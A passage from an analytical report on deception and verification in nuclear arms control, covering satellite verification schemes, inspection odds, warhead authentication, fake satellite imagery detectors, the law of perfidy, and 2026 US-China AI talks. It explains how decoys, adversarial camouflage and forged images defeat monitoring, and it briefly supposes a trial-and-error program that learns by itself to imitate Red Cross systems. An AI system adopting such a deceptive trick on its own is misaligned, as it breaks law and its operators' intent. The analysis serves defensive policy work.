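Even without deception, adding warheads to existing missiles is the change satellites are least able to detect, because it happens under the nose cone. By some estimates CFR cites, the United States could deploy 1,900 more warheads from its reserves within a decade, and Russia has even more in reserve. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects the range of intelligence estimates to widen without inspections, and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result.

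*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a way to restore some verification without the on-site inspections that Russia now opposes. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, exchange data again, and expose their weapons to each other's satellites at agreed times. The main steps would be opening silo doors as a satellite passes, painting codes on mobile launchers and bombers, and uncovering a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry its warheads.

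Cheating would still be possible under the proposal. A satellite could not tell a real re-entry vehicle from a dummy, but three cones would mean at most three warheads. That limit holds only while the satellite is watching, since a crew could mount more warheads afterwards. Painted codes are also easier to copy than a serial number that an inspector can examine up close. Still, a state would have to keep up the deception through every satellite pass, and the scheme would give much earlier notice of a large build-up than having no agreement.

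### What 18 inspections can find

Suppose a state declares that 100 sites hold no missiles, only decoys, but hides a real missile at five of them. Inspectors visit 18 of the 100 sites, chosen at random. The first hidden missile has an 82 in 100 chance of escaping a visit. If it does, 99 sites remain, of which the inspectors skip 81, and so on. The chance that they find at least one is

$$1-\frac{82}{100}\cdot\frac{81}{99}\cdot\frac{80}{98}\cdot\frac{79}{97}\cdot\frac{78}{96}\approx 0.64$$

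If the state disguises the missiles well enough to fool the inspectors at half of the violating sites they visit, the chance of finding at least one violating site falls from 64 to 38 per cent. The inspectors would need 37 visits, about twice as many, to restore the 64 per cent chance.

If the missiles stay where they are for three years and the inspectors draw a new random sample each year, the chance of finding at least one rises to 95 per cent without the disguise and 76 per cent with it. The second figure is probably too high, because a disguise that has fooled inspectors once is likely to fool them again.

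Real inspectors don't choose sites at random, which makes satellites more valuable. If satellite images correctly rule out 50 of the 100 sites, 18 visits to the other 50 find a hidden missile 90 per cent of the time. But a deceiver can exploit the inspectors' reliance on such signals. If false signals draw nine of the 18 visits to innocent sites, and the inspectors choose the other nine at random from the other 91 sites, their chance falls to 41 per cent. That is almost as damaging as the disguise, and it doesn't require fooling an inspector in person.

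Whether a 38 per cent risk of exposure deters a state from cheating depends on what it has to lose. A state with several hundred missiles probably would not take that risk for five more, but a state preparing to leave the treaty anyway might.

### Proving that a warhead is real

Inspectors under New START did not need to confirm that the objects on a missile were real warheads. Each object counted against the owner's limit, so a fake would have wasted part of that limit. The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would reverse the incentive, because a state could hand over convincing fakes and keep the real ones.

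Inspectors have long used radiation to tell weapons apart. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each missile. Under New START, inspectors could also use neutron detectors to check a host's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

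Proving that a warhead is absent is easier than proving that one is present, because an empty room contains no secret design to protect. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an exercise in Switzerland in which inspectors tested a device for confirming that a warhead is absent.

Proving that a warhead is present is hard because a measurement detailed enough to expose a good fake would also reveal the warhead's design. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed computer that reads the full measurement and shows only a green or red light. But the host may fear that the computer secretly records the design, and the inspectors may fear that it has a hidden switch that makes it always show green.

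In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this. Inspectors would send neutrons through the object onto a grid of detectors, which would already hold a number of counts that the host had loaded in secret. At each detector, the final total is

$$S = (N - T) + M$$

- *N* is a total that both sides agree in advance.
- *T* is the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through at that point, which only the host knows.
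- *N* − *T* is the number of counts that the host loads beforehand.
- *M* is the number that the object actually lets through.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, so the host loads that detector with 700 counts. If the object is genuine, every detector totals 1,000, apart from random variation of about 32, and the inspectors learn nothing about the 300. If the object is a dummy that lets 500 neutrons through, the detector's total is 1,200, and the fraud is obvious.

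A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a dummy instead. The method therefore uses a second warhead that the inspectors have reason to trust, such as one taken from a deployed missile of their choice. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which behind the object under test. If the host has loaded one set for a dummy, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the trusted warhead and giving the wrong total. Over five rounds, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

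In 2016, researchers at Princeton used metal cubes in place of warheads to test a method for confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. No treaty has used the method, and inspectors still need one warhead that they know to be genuine to compare others against.

A neural network inside an information barrier could also be trained to recognise warheads, but this would bring back the problem of adversarial camouflage. A host with a copy of the network could adjust a dummy until the network accepted it as a warhead. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, arms-control checks have worked because they rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. Unlike the neutron method, a neural network's verdict does not meet that standard.

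### Detecting fabricated satellite images

A state could also tamper with the images. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies of fake satellite images. They used a generative adversarial network to redraw parts of Tacoma, Washington, in the style of Seattle or Beijing, and tested ways to detect the fakes. Their collection of 4,032 real and 4,032 fake images became a standard test, but the fakes now look crude.

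Later detectors did well on fakes from generators they had been trained on. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on images from Zhao's collection and a much larger collection. The better network was right 95 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a very simple network trained on fakes from the image generator SDXL correctly distinguished them from real images 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Neither test shows how well a detector works on fakes from a generator it was not trained on, which is the kind a state would use.

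Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested this in November at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They trained five detectors on a new collection of real and fake images. The four stronger detectors caught 95 to 100 per cent of fakes from familiar generators, but only 72 to 83 per cent of fakes from unfamiliar ones. A detector trained on Zhao's images scored 100 per cent on those images but 48 per cent on the new collection, no better than chance.

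The detectors also misclassified genuine images from unfamiliar sources. One labelled 46 per cent of them fake, compared with 10 per cent of genuine images from familiar sources. The best of the five detectors mislabelled 7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, but even that rate would overwhelm an analyst with false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 images were fake, this detector would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 700 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be correct.

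A treaty cheat would be more likely to alter part of a real image than to invent a whole one, for example by covering a launcher with a copied patch of empty ground. Arndt and colleagues also tested software that marks which pixels someone has changed. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on forgeries like those it had trained on, but 0.27 on their new collection of forgeries. Training it on that collection raised the lower score to 0.80, though objects copied from elsewhere in the same image remained among the hardest to find.

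States and international bodies without their own satellites are the most vulnerable to forged satellite images. They can protect themselves by ordering another image from a different company or a radar satellite, because a forger who adds or removes a silo field must make the same change in every later image from every source. Mobile launchers are easier to fake or erase because they may have moved by the time another image is taken, so the later image can't show whether the first was forged. Forgery detectors also don't help when a genuine image shows an inflatable missile.

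### AI as an aid to inspectors

Machine learning can also help with verification. Morić and Korda's scheme would use it to detect, classify and count bombers in camera and radar images. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list undeclared uranium mines, production plants and weapons stores among the possible targets of remote monitoring. Software suits this kind of search because a person can examine whatever it flags, and a false alarm only wastes time. As with camouflaged vehicles, though, someone also has to check a share of the unflagged images.

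The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces similar problems. Wall's *Why Nuclear Inspections Start In Space* reports that satellite imagery is now central to this work and that inspectors want better tools. The IAEA also leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants. Software could pick out the few frames in which someone moves a container, so inspectors would not have to go through long recordings.

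A state could also use decoys to evade nuclear safeguards, for example by removing used fuel from a storage pool and leaving a dummy in its place. Used fuel makes the water around it glow, so inspectors compare the glow with what they would expect from the plant's records. A dummy can pick up some glow from nearby fuel, but software might be better than people at noticing that the pattern is slightly wrong. The operator would then have to fake the radiation as well as the appearance, which is much harder.

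AI can't replace inspectors' access to sites. For months after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, the IAEA could not visit Iran's bombed enrichment sites. Satellite images showed the damage but not what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* found a similar limit at nuclear test sites, where much of the activity visible from space had several possible explanations.

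### Which checks suffer most

Better deception threatens remote monitoring more than it does physical inspection. To fool a satellite, a decoy launcher needs the right shape, heat and radar echo, and companies already sell decoys with these features. To fool an inspector on site, the decoy also needs a serial number that matches the database, a plausible weight and, if the inspector brings a radiation detector, the right radiation. Machine learning makes it cheaper to imitate the shape, heat and radar echo, but helps little with the serial number, weight or radiation.

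Decoys and false images undermine verification more for some weapons and sites than for others. Monitors can watch a silo field for years as crews dig, pour concrete and lay cables, so a few false images or dummy vehicles won't hide it. Mobile launchers are the most vulnerable to deception, because monitors have to count them from brief glimpses and a good decoy can change the total. Storage sites are the next most vulnerable, since satellite images show only the roof and the traffic.

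Inspections are hard to fool, but they require a treaty and are easily lost. At 18 visits a year, inspectors also depend on satellites to direct them to the right places, so deception that fools remote sensors can mislead them too. No treaty has ever required China to let foreign inspectors count its missiles. Outsiders know roughly how many silos it has dug in its northern desert, but satellite images can't show whether a new silo holds a missile or is a decoy.

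## What laws and safeguards could limit the danger?

The law of war forbids only a narrow class of deceptions, and faking a missile attack is probably not among them. Protection against false alarms therefore depends mostly on how states check their warnings and what rivals tell each other in a crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but their public statements about it do not mention deception.

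### Ruses and perfidy

Armies may lawfully use ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The same article bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects you, or obliges you to protect them, while intending to betray that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by raising a white flag and then shooting the person who comes to accept the surrender.

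Price (2020), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, explains that a deception is a lawful ruse unless it is perfidious or breaks another specific rule. One such rule bans the misuse of protective emblems like the red cross, even if nobody is harmed. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, and they dispute how much harm its Article 37 covers.

An inflatable missile launcher is a lawful ruse. Operation Spiderweb came closer to breaking the law, because Ukraine hid its drones in cabins on ordinary-looking lorries, and pretending to be a civilian can be perfidy. But Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits using perfidy to kill, injure or capture people, so destroying parked bombers would not by itself violate it.

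The ban on perfidy exists so that soldiers can safely spare ambulances and accept surrenders. Faking signals of an incoming missile is dangerous, but it is not perfidy because it involves no false claim to legal protection. The ban also applies only in an armed conflict, and a nuclear crisis may begin before one starts.

### When the victim is a machine

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by three legal scholars, describes a hypothetical attack in which an AI surveillance system spots a convoy at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes and move like a medical evacuation, so the system recommends holding fire, and a second system accepts the recommendation. The vehicles are actually uncrewed carriers, which release attack drones and cause casualties among the defenders.

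This is perfidy under Article 37 only if software can be led to "believe" something. On one reading it can't, because it only calculates scores, so the law covers only the deception of people. The three scholars prefer a functional reading, in which it is enough that the system held fire because of the false signal.

They mainly argue that the narrower reading would penalise armies for obeying the law. The more reliably a system spares ambulances, the easier it is to exploit, and if exploiting it were legal, armies would have a reason to build systems that ignore protective signals. This is a strong argument about what the law should be but weaker evidence of what it is, because the drafters wrote Article 37 with people in mind and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

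An attacker might also use a pattern that software reads as an ambulance but a person would not. The table applies the two readings to four cases.

| Case | If only deceiving a person counts | If deceiving a machine also counts |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy launcher draws a missile | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |
| A vehicle with the pattern gets close to enemy soldiers and kills them | Probably lawful | Perfidy |
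| A vehicle with the pattern carries supplies past enemy drones and attacks nobody | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| A military supply lorry displays a red cross and attacks nobody | Unlawful misuse of an emblem | Unlawful misuse of an emblem |

The supply vehicle with the pattern is probably lawful because it harms nobody and displays nothing that a person would recognise as an emblem. But lawyers disagree about what counts as a protected sign when a computer is detecting it. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) notes that lawyers have not settled whether internet addresses or metadata count.

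The 2025 article also describes how this kind of misuse could happen by accident. A program that learns by trial and error to protect a military network might discover that attackers tend to spare the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and start to imitate its systems. The article concludes that this would break the ban on misusing emblems, whether or not the operators intended it and whether the imitation fooled a person or a program.

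Perfidy requires intent, which would be hard to prove. A state could say that its software had learned the trick by itself, and investigators would need access to the software and its design records to test that claim. Once a trick works, a state can also copy it across a whole fleet.

### When false data sends a strike towards civilians

On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Software could do something similar by making an enemy's targeting system falsely detect a headquarters in a village. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (July 2026), Corn, a former chief lawyer of U.S. Cyber Command, asks who is then responsible for the civilians who die, and treats the question as unsettled.

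One possible test of legal responsibility is control. Corn cites the Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law on new military technology, under which anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use to the extent, and for as long as, they control it. An army that takes over an enemy drone and steers it into a hospital has therefore carried out the attack itself. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* reaches the same conclusion about hijacked weapons, but describes control as harder to assign when an adversarial pattern makes a weapon briefly misclassify an object.

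Corn doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control. If it did, the enemy could arguably escape its own duty to check what it was attacking. Another possible test is whether the deceiver could have foreseen the harm. Under this test, a planner who puts a false headquarters in a village would share responsibility for the deaths there, because they were foreseeable.

Putting the false headquarters in an empty field avoids the problem but may be less convincing, since real headquarters often occupy buildings. An opponent who notices that the false ones always stand in fields will learn to ignore them. The foreseeability test therefore makes deception less effective, and commanders under pressure may resist it.

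### Checking a warning before acting on it

Comparing different kinds of sensor is the best-tested safeguard, and it exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In a strict version, officers would treat a warning as real only if satellites and radars both indicated an attack. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, independently of the other, both would do so on the same day once in 100 million days. If each detected 99 per cent of attacks, the two together would confirm about 98 per cent.

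The strict rule is weak because an attacker can prevent any confirmation by blinding the radars. A state therefore needs a second rule for when one kind of sensor is out of action, but a deceiver can exploit it by blinding the radars and feeding false signals to the satellites. The safeguard is also expensive, and most nuclear-armed states have no warning satellites of their own.

Digital signatures could help counter false images. A camera or satellite operator calculates a short code from the picture's data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the picture and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA, an industry standard, works this way, and some camera makers have adopted it.

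A properly signed satellite image of an inflatable missile is still misleading, because a digital signature can't show that the scene was genuine. Signing systems can also fail. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it had not taken. Most of the cost of signing is in equipping cameras and protecting the keys. Many genuine pictures will be unsigned for years, and if people come to expect signatures, a government could dismiss those pictures as fakes.

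The ICRC has developed a digital protective emblem with certificates that are very hard to forge, and NATO's cyber defence centre tested it in an exercise. A targeting system that accepted only certified ambulances as genuine would be much harder to trick. But it might attack a real ambulance whose transmitter had failed, even though that ambulance would still have legal protection.

Armed forces can also test their decision aids by feeding them planted reports, decoys and false signals, and recording how often the recommendations are wrong. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar trials. That estimate doesn't apply to an opponent, who will look for a deception that works instead of choosing one at random. Testers have to repeat the tests after each update and keep the results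 secret, because they list the program's weaknesses.

Tests should include the people who use the software. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used throughout nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in their information. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, points out that Stanislav Petrov had one alarm to consider in 1983 and time to doubt it, while an AI system might present dozens of confident alerts at once. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of 24 alerts, checking them all would take 48 minutes, longer than a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States.

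### Decision time and hotlines

Leaders who get an alarm can launch at once or wait for more evidence. Suppose that launching by mistake would cost a state 100 units. If the attack is real, waiting costs an extra *L* units because some of the state's weapons are destroyed before it can use them. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the probability that the alarm is real is below

$$\frac{100}{100 + L}$$

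For a state whose missiles would mostly survive, *L* might be 5, and its leaders should wait unless they are more than 95 per cent sure an alarm is real. For a state that could lose nearly everything, *L* might be 100, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. In the earlier severe-crisis example, 91 per cent of alarms were real, so the first state would wait and the second would launch. Decoys and mobile launchers can therefore give leaders more time to decide by helping missiles survive. A promise to wait is not very credible from a state without a secure force.

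Governments can also slow the steps before a launch. In the RSIS commentary, Phua recommends procedures that separate internal alerts and reversible readiness from visible troop movements, public statements and commitments to allies. An internal alert gives staff more time without showing the opponent anything. However, forces may be less ready if the attack is real, and a leaked alert could still look like preparation for war.

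A hotline lets one government tell another that a launch or a cyberattack was an accident. It costs little, but it works only if the other side answers. Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

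Even a prompt answer on a hotline may not settle much, because a state about to attack would also deny it. The caller should offer something the other side can check, such as the path and landing point of a stray rocket. The hotline also has to make callers hard to impersonate, since a hoax caller alarmed Pakistan in 2008 without any AI.

Sharing warning data directly would give each side information it could check. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened.

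### A promise not to deceive warning and command systems

Nuclear powers could promise not to feed false data into each other's warning and command systems. The nearest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not ban the interference itself.

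A ban on all deception of warning sensors would cover the decoys that missiles release in flight to help a retaliatory force get past defences, and might also restrict hiding mobile launchers. A narrower promise never to simulate a nuclear attack would not affect these protections, and states could easily accept it because they already have little reason to provoke a nuclear-armed opponent in this way.

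The greater danger is deception in a conventional war. A state that promised not to spoof or blind its opponent's warning sensors would give up a way of getting its own conventional missiles through. The promise would do the most good during such a war, but a state that was losing would be the most tempted to break it.

Nobody could check compliance with limits on spoofing in advance. Inspectors can count missiles, but spoofing software fits on any computer, and ordinary jamming equipment may be able to do the same job. After an incident, the victim could look for traces of interference in its sensor records, but it might still be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction or to rule out a third country. To convince anyone else, it would have to reveal how its sensors work and how they failed.

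A promise not to deceive other countries' sensors could help a cheater, because leaders who trusted it would take an alarm more seriously. The promise would be safest if officers kept checking alarms as though it did not exist. It could still be useful, because military planners would find it harder to include such deception in routine war plans, and allies could condemn a clear breach.

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes recommendations by two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI attacking those systems autonomously, along with a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither proposal, as reported, would stop a human from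 ordering a deception. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), their meeting in September 2026 was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with a round due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. It is unclear from public reports whether the November round took place.

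The incident channel has no published rules. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the United States and China have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. It also notes that the talks began two days after CNN reported that the United States had nearly boarded a Chinese ship, though neither government has linked the two events.

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and compares them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to set thresholds and follow through, leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process".

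On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military operations, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

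In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These pledges could prevent a machine from launching an attack by itself, but they don't stop false information from misleading the person who decides. Humans were in charge throughout the preparations to board the Chinese ship, for example. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own would barely lower the danger of an accidental launch. Jiang also worries that without a shared definition of "meaningful human control", the two countries could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

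Neither the Chinese accounts of the two summits nor the White House's published wording on the AI dialogue mentions deception, spoofing or data poisoning. The planned military memorandum would be a more natural place for a commitment on these practices than an AI dialogue that grew out of trade talks, because the armed forces operate both the warning systems and the equipment that could deceive them.
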